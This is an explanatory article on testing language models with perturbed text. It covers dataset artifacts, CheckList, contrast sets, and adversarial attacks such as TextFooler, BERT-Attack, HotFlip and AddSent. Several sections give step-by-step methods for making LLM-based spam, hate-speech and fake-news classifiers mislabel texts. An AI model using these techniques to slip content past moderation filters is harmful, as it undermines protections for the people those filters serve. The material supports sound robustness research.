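# Testing language models with automatically altered text, and what happens when names are changed

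## What a test with altered text measures

Researchers usually measure a language model's skill at a task by the share of right answers it gives on a held-out test set, a collection of examples that it did not see in training. In a test with altered text, a person or, more often, a program makes a controlled change (a perturbation) to the examples, such as substituting a synonym, adding a typo or an extra sentence, or renaming somebody in the story. A human reader could still find the right answer, so if the model no longer can, the original score overstated its abilities.

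Most of this work uses one of three tasks. In text classification, a system sorts texts into fixed categories, such as labeling an airline passenger's tweet positive, negative or neutral. In natural language inference (NLI), a system decides how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that crowd workers received this example as guidance for writing SNLI, a large NLI dataset.

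In extractive reading comprehension, the model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, with 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. In one example, a paragraph describes precipitation as falling under gravity, the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the accepted answer is "gravity".

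Accuracy is enough for scoring labels, but spans of text need finer measures. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to an accepted one. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the accepted answer) and recall (the share of words in the accepted answer that appear in the model's). If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model selects "monsoon trough", EM is zero. The scoring ignores "the", so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.67.

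The models come in two kinds. A fine-tuned model is a pretrained model, such as Google's BERT, that researchers have trained further on examples of one task. BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD only marks the start and end of a span of text. A large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4o gets its task in a prompt, for instance two sentences followed by a request to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and generates its reply as text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) that more can go wrong with an LLM because the wording of the instruction matters as well as the wording of the example.

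### What a held-out score can hide

Test examples normally come from the same pool as the training examples. If the people who wrote them had habits, those habits appear in both sets, and a model that has learned only the habits will do well on the test.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on NLI hypotheses without the premises, which ought to make the task impossible. It still got 67% right on SNLI and 52–54% on the two test sets of MultiNLI (or MNLI), a more varied dataset where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. Crowd workers had often used "no", "never" or "nobody" to write a contradiction quickly, and the classifier had learned this pattern. The researchers then divided the SNLI test set into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. One of the best NLI systems of the time scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4%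 on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

LLMs have mostly not trained on these tasks in the same way, so one might expect them to be free of the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items and computed how much of each system's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance)

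On MNLI, every system that answered directly kept 36–72%, whether or not it was fine-tuned. The figure was 14–29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did not follow this pattern (43% against 38%), and it was tested on only 400 items per task.

To check whether the models had simply memorised MNLI, the researchers built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text. With nouns deleted, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. Deleting function words such as "not" instead reversed the advantage in all seven models tested this way. The exact figures are uncertain because the set is small and most items have a single volunteer's label, but memorisation does not easily explain the reversal.

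With the text intact, LLMs got 93–98% of the cue-free items right, which suggests that they can do the inference. The old benchmark doesn't test this well, because a model that draws the inference scores about the same as one that detects the word "never". Models can also answer correctly without relying on cues or reading the passage. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from a set of biomedical yes/no questions, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the biology.

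### Adversarial accuracy

Deleting nouns ruins the text and checks whether the model succeeds when it shouldn't. Most tests do the reverse: they keep the text answerable and check whether the model fails. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave this a definition. Let p be a passage, q a question, a the accepted answer and f the model. Standard accuracy over a test set D is the average of a score v, in their case F1:

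Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

An adversary A is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

A model's adversarial accuracy depends on the adversary used to measure it, and a weak adversary makes the model look more robust than it is. Jia and Liang's main program, AddSent, appends a misleading sentence to the passage. When it found nothing suitable to add, it returned the original example, which was no harder than before.

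They require the altered example to be valid, meaning that a human would judge a′ the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise, the model's correct answer may be marked wrong. The example must also be close to the original in some sense, since a lower score on quite different questions might only mean that those questions are harder. An adversarial example is a valid test input chosen because it makes a model answer wrongly.

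The idea came from image recognition, where it is easy to alter an input without changing its correct label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make the network give a different label. They always found one, and it was usually too faint to see, so an altered picture of a dog still showed a dog.

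Text can't be altered invisibly, because words are discrete and any substitution shows. Changing even one word can change the meaning, as when "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" becomes "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?". Researchers therefore use looser standards than invisibility, and *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes two that are easily confused. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if readers agree that the text still means the same thing. It is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, or changes only as new names require.

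Logic puzzles show the difference between these standards, because an edit can change what a clue means without changing the correct answer. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) reversed clues, for example by moving a blue book from the right of a yellow one to its left, and kept only the edits for which a solver program confirmed that the final answer had not changed. Average accuracy hardly moved (one model went from 81.2% to 82.1% on one dataset), but individual answers kept flipping between right and wrong, so an unchanged average is weak evidence that a model is stable.

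### Too sensitive or too stable

Oversensitivity means changing the answer when a perturbation should make no difference. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give this pair of questions about a passage on early steam engines:

- What was the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine?
- What was the ideal udty of a Newcomen engine?

With the typo, a fine-tuned BERT model changed its answer from 7 million to 5 million.

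Overstability is the opposite fault, treating two texts alike when the difference between them matters. Jia and Liang illustrate it with these sentences:

- Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880.
- Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881.

A model that reads only the sentence about Tadakatsu and reports that Tesla moved to Chicago has matched the words and missed the man.

A tester who looks for only one of these faults can mistake the other for a strength. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) tested both changes that should alter a chatbot's reply and changes that should not. One system, DynoNet, remained stable under the changes that should have mattered, which the paper attributes to the system ignoring everything in the input except the names of entities.

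LLMs show both faults. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 LLMs and found that, when the meaning was preserved, changes of wording lowered scores more than changes of syntax. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested overstability with 30 pairs of riddles, each pair made up of a real riddle and an altered version without the trick. In one real riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Nine LLMs averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. None of the models ran with extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that work through a problem before answering. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the altered riddles correctly.

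### CheckList and contrast sets

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed their approach from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its code. Their toolkit, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which change a text in a way that should not alter its label and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment. Such swaps changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment model 20.8% of the time and Amazon's 14.8%. The test needs no labelled data because it compares a model's predictions with each other.

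A model that calls every tweet negative passes every invariance test, because its output never changes. CheckList therefore adds two other kinds of test. In directional tests, the output should change in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Minimum functionality tests use batches of simple examples with known answers. A BERT model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD did badly on these simple examples. When told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, then asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark", and it failed every item of that form.

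Contrast sets reverse the invariance test by making small edits that should change the answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts edited test examples by hand, without consulting a model. In one film review, they changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and a failure to connect with the audience to "a deep connection", which changed the label from negative to positive. Much of the review's wording stayed the same, along with any cues it carried. The researchers call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets, because adversarial edits change the model's decision but not the right answer.

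BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. On DROP, a reading dataset that requires arithmetic, a specialised model fell from 79.9 to 54.2 F1. Gardner and colleagues also computed consistency, which gives credit only when a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. The DROP model's consistency was 39%. The edited film reviews were barely harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On Quoref, another reading dataset, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the model's drop may be because the edited examples were harder. A good result on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because no contrast set covers every edit that could matter.

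The design has since been applied to LLMs. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, each with a new answer. The models were near perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. People wrote these variants by hand too, because a program that changes a text's answer normally has to work out the new one, which is the task being tested. There are exceptions, such as logic puzzles, where a solver can find the new answer. Entity renaming avoids the problem by replacing the name of a person, place or organisation consistently throughout a passage, its question and its answer. If the answer was "Prague" and Prague is now "Lisbon", the new answer is "Lisbon".

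### Random changes, searches and access to the model

Some perturbations follow a fixed rule or a random draw, so every model can be given the same altered test. Others come from a search, which tries many changes against one model and keeps whichever cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues tried both on images of handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while changes found by search, at a small fraction of that strength, left none. Random changes estimate how often a kind of alteration causes errors. A search checks whether it can find any alteration that does, so a model can do well on one measure and very badly on the other.

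How well a search works depends on what the tester can see. With white-box access, the tester can see the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the error. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses gradients to change every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs.

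Black-box tests differ in how much access to the model they need. One of Jia and Liang's programs adds a random sentence from a pool that people have approved, without using the model at all. AddSent tries the approved sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it needs the model's answers. A third program, AddAny, builds a string of words in small steps. It needs the model's probabilities for the possible answers, because the answer alone may stay the same for many steps and not show which changes are helping.

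A score is also harder to interpret when the tester can't get the model's probabilities. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got them from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. With nouns removed, DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. Its raw accuracy suggested that it kept 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for its general preference for certain labels raised this to 49%. Mistral's 36%, the lowest on MNLI after DeepSeek's correction, is a raw figure that the researchers couldn't correct, and it may well be too low.

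## How word-substitution attacks find text that changes a prediction

Researchers call a program that searches for adversarial examples an attack, even when its only purpose is testing. Many attacks on text replace words with synonyms. If a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W versions of it, as Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi point out in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021). A 20-word film review with 50 substitutes per word has more than 10^34 versions. Checking each version takes one query, meaning one run of the model, so an attack can't try them all and needs a good way to choose which to try.

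Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, sorted 16 published attacks by their parts and released a software library, also called TextAttack, in which users can recombine them. There are four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, success usually means any wrong label, but a tester can also aim for a particular wrong label.
- The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with its neighbour in a thesaurus or swapping two letters.
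- The constraints reject unacceptable edits, for example those that change a word's part of speech or alter too much of the text.
- The search method decides which edits to try on the model, in what order, and which to keep.

To use a synonym attack against a translation system, a researcher only has to write a new goal function, such as one that requires every word of the translation to change. The transformation doesn't check whether an edit is acceptable, so the validity of the final text depends on the constraints. In the library's own example of a successful attack, replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changed a BERT model's prediction from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

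### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a black-box attack on classifiers, including NLI models. The attack needs the model's probabilities.

It starts by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how the model's probabilities change. Let X be the text, Y its correct label, and F_Y(X) the probability that the model gives to Y. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion of word w, the importance of w is the drop in that probability:

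I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion makes the model predict another label Z, the rise in Z's probability counts as well:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. It then takes the remaining words in order, most important first, and does the following with each:

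1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors. These are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Ordinary word vectors also put "good" near "bad", since the two occur in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors, whose makers adjusted them to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Candidates below a minimum similarity drop out.
2. It removes candidates with a different part of speech from the original word.
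3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the versions before and after with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. If the similarity is below a threshold, the candidate goes.
4. It runs the target model on the versions that are left. If any of them changes the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original text and stops.
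5. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, provided that at least one lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to try. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never undoes an earlier choice.

Here is how this might go with the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The candidates and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.91 probability of being positive, and the deletions have these effects:

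| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| acting | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.04 |

Without "superb" the model predicts "negative", so the second formula applies: positive falls by 0.61, negative rises by 0.61, and the importance is 1.22. "But" comes second, but it is a stop word and drops out. ("The" and "is" are also stop words.)

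TextFooler therefore begins with "superb". The part-of-speech filter removes "splendidly" because it is an adverb. "Lavish" is an adjective, but it lowers the sentence similarity to 0.79, below the threshold of 0.84. Of the remaining candidates, "magnificent" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.88 and "splendid" lowers it to 0.62. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "splendid" and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performance" then lowers the probability to 0.46, and "conduct" lowers it to 0.31, so either word changes the label to "negative". TextFooler chooses "performance" because it leaves the text closer to the original, even though "conduct" lowers the probability further.

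The finished example is "The plot is thin but the performance is splendid", which a reader would still call a favourable review. Finding it took 14 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and four for the candidates that passed the filters. A real run takes more, because each word can have up to 50 candidates.

### The settings TextFooler really used

Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between a word and its replacement. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the figure as 0.5. The lower figure is correct, since both TextFooler's released code and some test results show a cutoff of 0.5, according to a comment in TextAttack's source code. So TextFooler accepted looser "synonyms" than its paper suggests, and people who later rated its output were on average unsure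 whether the meaning had been preserved.

The sentence check had a bug that made it stricter. TextFooler's code measured the angle between two sentence vectors but forgot to divide it by π. With the division, the threshold of 0.5 would have allowed vectors up to 90 degrees apart, which is hardly a restriction. Without it, the limit was about 29 degrees, equivalent to a threshold of 0.84 on the apparently intended scale.

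TextAttack's version of the attack also differs from the published description in other ways. It allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, which might explain one of the errors that Jin and colleagues list, where "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". It compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up. (The algorithm printed in the paper does this too, although the paper's prose describes a comparison with the original.) It skips the sentence check on texts shorter than 15 words, so "lavish" would have remained a candidate in the example above.

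The last point may explain why removing the sentence check had less effect on SNLI than on film reviews. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on one film-review dataset, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The average similarity between the altered and original SNLI texts also barely changed (0.45 to 0.44), which they attributed to the encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so another possible explanation is that the check was rarely on.

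### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack 1,000 test examples from each dataset. On IMDB, whose film reviews average 215 words, the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, around 13 per review, and queried BERT about 1,134 times for each review. On MR, a set of film reviews averaging 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and 166 queries per review. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified reviews for which the search finds a perturbation that changes the prediction, was 85% on IMDB and 87% on MR. BERT was one of the best models available for these tasks at the time, and it held up somewhat better than the two older kinds of network in the same experiment, one of which fell to 0.0% on IMDB.

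Most of the effect depended on choosing the right words to replace. When the researchers chose words at random instead of by ranking, and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 59.2% on SNLI instead of 4.0%. So BERT withstood most synonym replacements but failed on particular ones that the search was good at finding.

These failures were also fairly specific to the model under attack. When Jin and colleagues gave the two older networks the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the networks still classified 84–85% of them correctly. The SNLI examples fooled other models more often, and two other NLI models classified 55–58% of them correctly.

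TextFooler was least effective on a dataset of real and fake news, where BERT kept 19.3% accuracy. This was because TextFooler could easily make BERT classify real articles as fake, but had much more trouble making it classify fake articles as real.

### Changing the search

TextFooler's greedy search takes little computation, but it keeps early replacements that turn out to be useless. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of altered texts. The attack, GeneticAttack, starts with 60 copies of the text and replaces one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the context, and the attack uses the one that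 most raises the probability of the wrong label.

If none of the 60 copies fools the classifier, the best one passes unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation are children of two parents each, and copies that came closer to fooling the classifier are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, so a useless change can disappear. The attack then replaces one more word in the child. It stops after 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words (25% for NLI).

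Against a recurrent network trained on IMDB, GeneticAttack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that repeated the replacement step without a population succeeded 52% of the time and changed more words. In one negative review, GeneticAttack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters", after which the network classified the review as positive. The new adjectives are, if anything, more negative than "terrible". The success rate on SNLI was lower, at 70%, partly because a nine-word hypothesis has few words to change.

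TextFooler had a reported success rate of 99.7% on IMDB against the same type of network, but its constraints were looser. Morris and colleagues found that, under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeds slightly more often than the greedy one but uses over 40 times as many queries.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries the greedy search needs. Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word, and Maheshwary and colleagues object that it's also hard to interpret, because a prediction may change either because the deleted word mattered or because the sentence no longer makes sense without it. They instead rank words by the product of two other scores. The first comes from a separate model, trained on different data, which estimates the importance of all the words in one pass without querying the target. The second measures how far synonyms of the word can move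 the target's prediction. To save queries on this second score, the attack sorts the possible replacements into groups that produce similar sentences and tests one sentence from each group. The attack used about 75% fewer queries than earlier attacks, and its success rate was less than 2% lower.

### Changing where the edits come from

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for a word regardless of the sentence it is in. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidates from BERT, which can propose words that suit their surroundings because it was originally trained largely to fill in hidden words. The attack first ranks the words much as TextFooler does, but hides each word from the target model instead of deleting it. It then runs a BERT that has not been fine-tuned for the task over the text once and collects the most probable words at each position.

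The attack leaves the original word visible at this stage. If it hid the last word of "I like the cat", BERT might predict "dog", which fits just as well but means something else. Keeping the word visible makes BERT more likely to predict similar words, but doesn't guarantee synonyms. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

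BERT-Attack lowered fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It changed 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1% and used 454 queries instead of 1,134. On SNLI hypotheses, TextFooler lowered accuracy more, to 4.0% compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack also has loose constraints. It accepts a sentence similarity as low as 0.2 and allows up to 40% of the words to change, so a replacement that reads smoothly but changes the meaning can easily get through.

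With white-box access, an attack can estimate the effect of an edit without trying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for single characters. Their classifier reads each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character a with character b at some position moves the 1, and the gradient predicts roughly how much the model's error J will change:

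change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Here x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the two characters at that position. One run of the model and one gradient computation give this estimate for every possible replacement. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has about 14,000 possible replacements, and a black-box attack would need a query for each. To combine several edits, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each step instead of only the best one.

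Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one news item switched the classifier's prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when the researchers required 90% confidence in the wrong answer.

The same method did poorly with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have a similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. With one or two replacements per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had classified correctly. TextFooler used a similarity cutoff of 0.5 and did not limit the number of replacements, which probably explains much of its higher success rate, though the comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

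Misspelling attacks can also work without gradients. DeepWordBug, for example, ranks words using the model's outputs, then inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters in the important ones. Its main constraint is a limit on character edits, which is 30 in TextAttack's version. When Morris and colleagues ran this version on fine-tuned BERT models, it succeeded on 78.2% of MR reviews and 60.7% of items from AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. BERT splits words it doesn't know into fragments, so a typo can turn an informative word into pieces that carry little of its meaning.

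### Word substitution against large language models

Small fine-tuned classifiers are still in use, so attacks on them remain relevant. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes one such attack, reports that a fine-tuned BERT costs less to run than two seven-billion-parameter LLMs and classified 98.4% of 1,000 examples from one dataset correctly, compared with 98.1% and 95.6% for the LLMs.

The main difficulty in attacking an LLM is that many commercial services return only text. TextFooler needs probabilities to rank the words and to tell whether a replacement has helped. Earlier attacks that use only the predicted label usually start by replacing words at random until the label changes. This damages the text badly, so they then repair as much of it as they can while checking that the label stays wrong.

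Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) avoid this in *Confidence Elicitation* by asking the LLM how sure it is. In their sentiment test, one prompt asks for 20 guesses at the label and a second asks for a confidence level for each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". The attack converts these levels into points from 5 to 1, adds up the points for each label, and treats each label's share of the total as its probability. It then picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses, and keeps those that lower the stated confidence in the current answer. Against Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded more often and with fewer queries than SSPAttack, a leading attack of the older kind.

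For this attack to work, an LLM's stated confidence only has to fall as the model gets closer to a mistake, and the researchers found it informative enough in both models. The attacker must also be able to ask the model how confident it is, which an application that returns only "spam" or "not spam" doesn't allow.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, use nothing but the label and try to get by with few queries. Their attack also begins with a mangled text, but it then samples at random among possible improvements instead of settling one word after another. At each step it proposes a synonym at one of the altered positions and computes the chance of accepting the new version x′ in place of the current version x:

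α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)])

The score π is the quality of the text (its similarity to the original, share of changed words, grammar and fluency) multiplied by how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far. The terms g favour moves towards texts closer in meaning to the original. The attack queries the model only when it accepts a proposal, so it can discard poor candidates without using queries. Because it sometimes accepts a worse version, it can also escape dead ends where a greedy search would get stuck. Guo and colleagues tested six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, and report better results than earlier label-only attacks on all their measures.

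Small edits made without a search rarely change the predictions of large models. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack, an older method in which an LLM follows fixed instructions to add typos, substitute synonyms or paraphrase. Its success rate against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B was at most 1.2% on each of five datasets covering spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, even though the researchers had switched off the filters that normally reject heavily altered texts.

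### Texts written by cooperating LLMs

Sultana and colleagues' own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses LLMs to plan the edits as well as to make them. When the target has classified a text correctly, one LLM explains what probably led to that label. A second turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, a third follows them to rewrite it, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the target still answers correctly, or the similarity is too low, the LLMs use this feedback to try again, for up to eight further rounds. The attack has access only to the target's label. It isn't limited to word substitution and can change whole sentences.

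In the main experiment, the same LLM was both the target and the attacker. The researchers then gave the successful examples to other classifiers that had not been used in the attack, such as a BERT model for toxic comments. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o's examples on another classifier | Llama's examples on another classifier |
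|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5 | 63.5 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 61.3 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 90.9 |
| Fake news | 65.5 | 100 | 72.0 | 100 |

The attack also works when one model writes the texts and a different model is the target. It succeeded 48–93% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama-3-70B was the target. With GPT-4o, the attack cost about seven cents per text. A simpler version, in which a single LLM explains, plans and rewrites, cost one and a half cents per text and usually succeeded less often.

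These rates are hard to trust because an LLM also decides whether a rewritten text is still similar enough to the original, and Llama-3-70B did this poorly. On the two spam datasets, the simpler version fooled it more often than the full one (74% and 75%), but when the researchers read the rewritten texts, they found that many were short fragments of the original message that Llama had still scored as highly similar.

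How easily the examples fool other classifiers is also ambiguous. TextFooler's film reviews mostly failed to fool models other than the one they were made for, as expected of texts that exploit one model's quirks. If a rewritten text fools every classifier, it may exploit a weakness they share, or it may deserve a different label. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their hate speech and toxic comments often came out less aggressive, that placeholders often replaced the suspicious links and phone numbers in spam, and that some of the fake news turned into made-up scenarios. A classifier that no longer calls a softened message hateful may well be right, and the attack scores highest on hate speech.

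## Misleading sentences added to a reading passage

Attacks that rewrite a text have to preserve its meaning, but often don't. Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing passages to test reading models, but reliable paraphrasing programs were hard to build because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. So they added a sentence to the passage and left the original text unchanged.

The added sentence should differ in meaning from the one that answers the question, so edits that change meaning are useful here. The example remains valid as long as the added sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer. A model that takes its answer from the added sentence is overstable.

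Jia and Liang put the misleading sentence at the end of the passage. A sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and one added at the beginning would be where readers expect a topic sentence.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

One of their examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent turns it into a misleading sentence in four steps:

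1. It alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with nearby words in a set of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question is now "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, and the researchers chose one fake answer for each. For a person it is "Jeff Dean". The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
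3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the statement. Five people each edit it, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent uses whichever produces the model's worst answer, and AddOneSent picks one at random.

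### AddAny

AddAny doesn't try to write a sentence. It looks for any ten words that mislead the model when they follow the passage, and it starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each one it tries 20 more random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

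expected F1 = Σ P(â) · F1(â, a)

The sum runs over all the answers â the model could give, P(â) is the model's probability for each, and a is the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9, and its other candidates share no words with "Prague", the expected F1 is 0.9. A word that lowers the expected F1 to 0.7 has helped the attack, even though the model still answers "Prague".

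AddAny stops when the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes over the ten positions don't achieve this, it adds four new random starting points and makes up to three more passes on all of them. A single example can take thousands of queries. The result is gibberish that contains many of the question's words. A variant, AddCommon, uses only the common words.

### What misled the models and what misled people

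Jia and Liang tested models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They used four models while developing the method, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve others. The table shows average F1. The AddOneSent averages for models are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | – | – |
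| The four development models | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | – | – |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but most of that drop comes from how AddSent chooses its sentence. It tries up to five and keeps the one with the worst result. Different people answered each version, and people occasionally make mistakes, so the chance that at least one of five groups would make one was high even if the added sentences had no effect. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text doesn't make such random mistakes. AddOneSent gives people only one chance to make a mistake, and they lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost 28.8.

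When AddSent caused one of the four development models to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the model took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had misled one model and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

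The models did better on short questions, which fits the idea that they were matching words. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it creates the misleading sentence. That sentence still shares most of its words with a long question, but it may share few with a short one.

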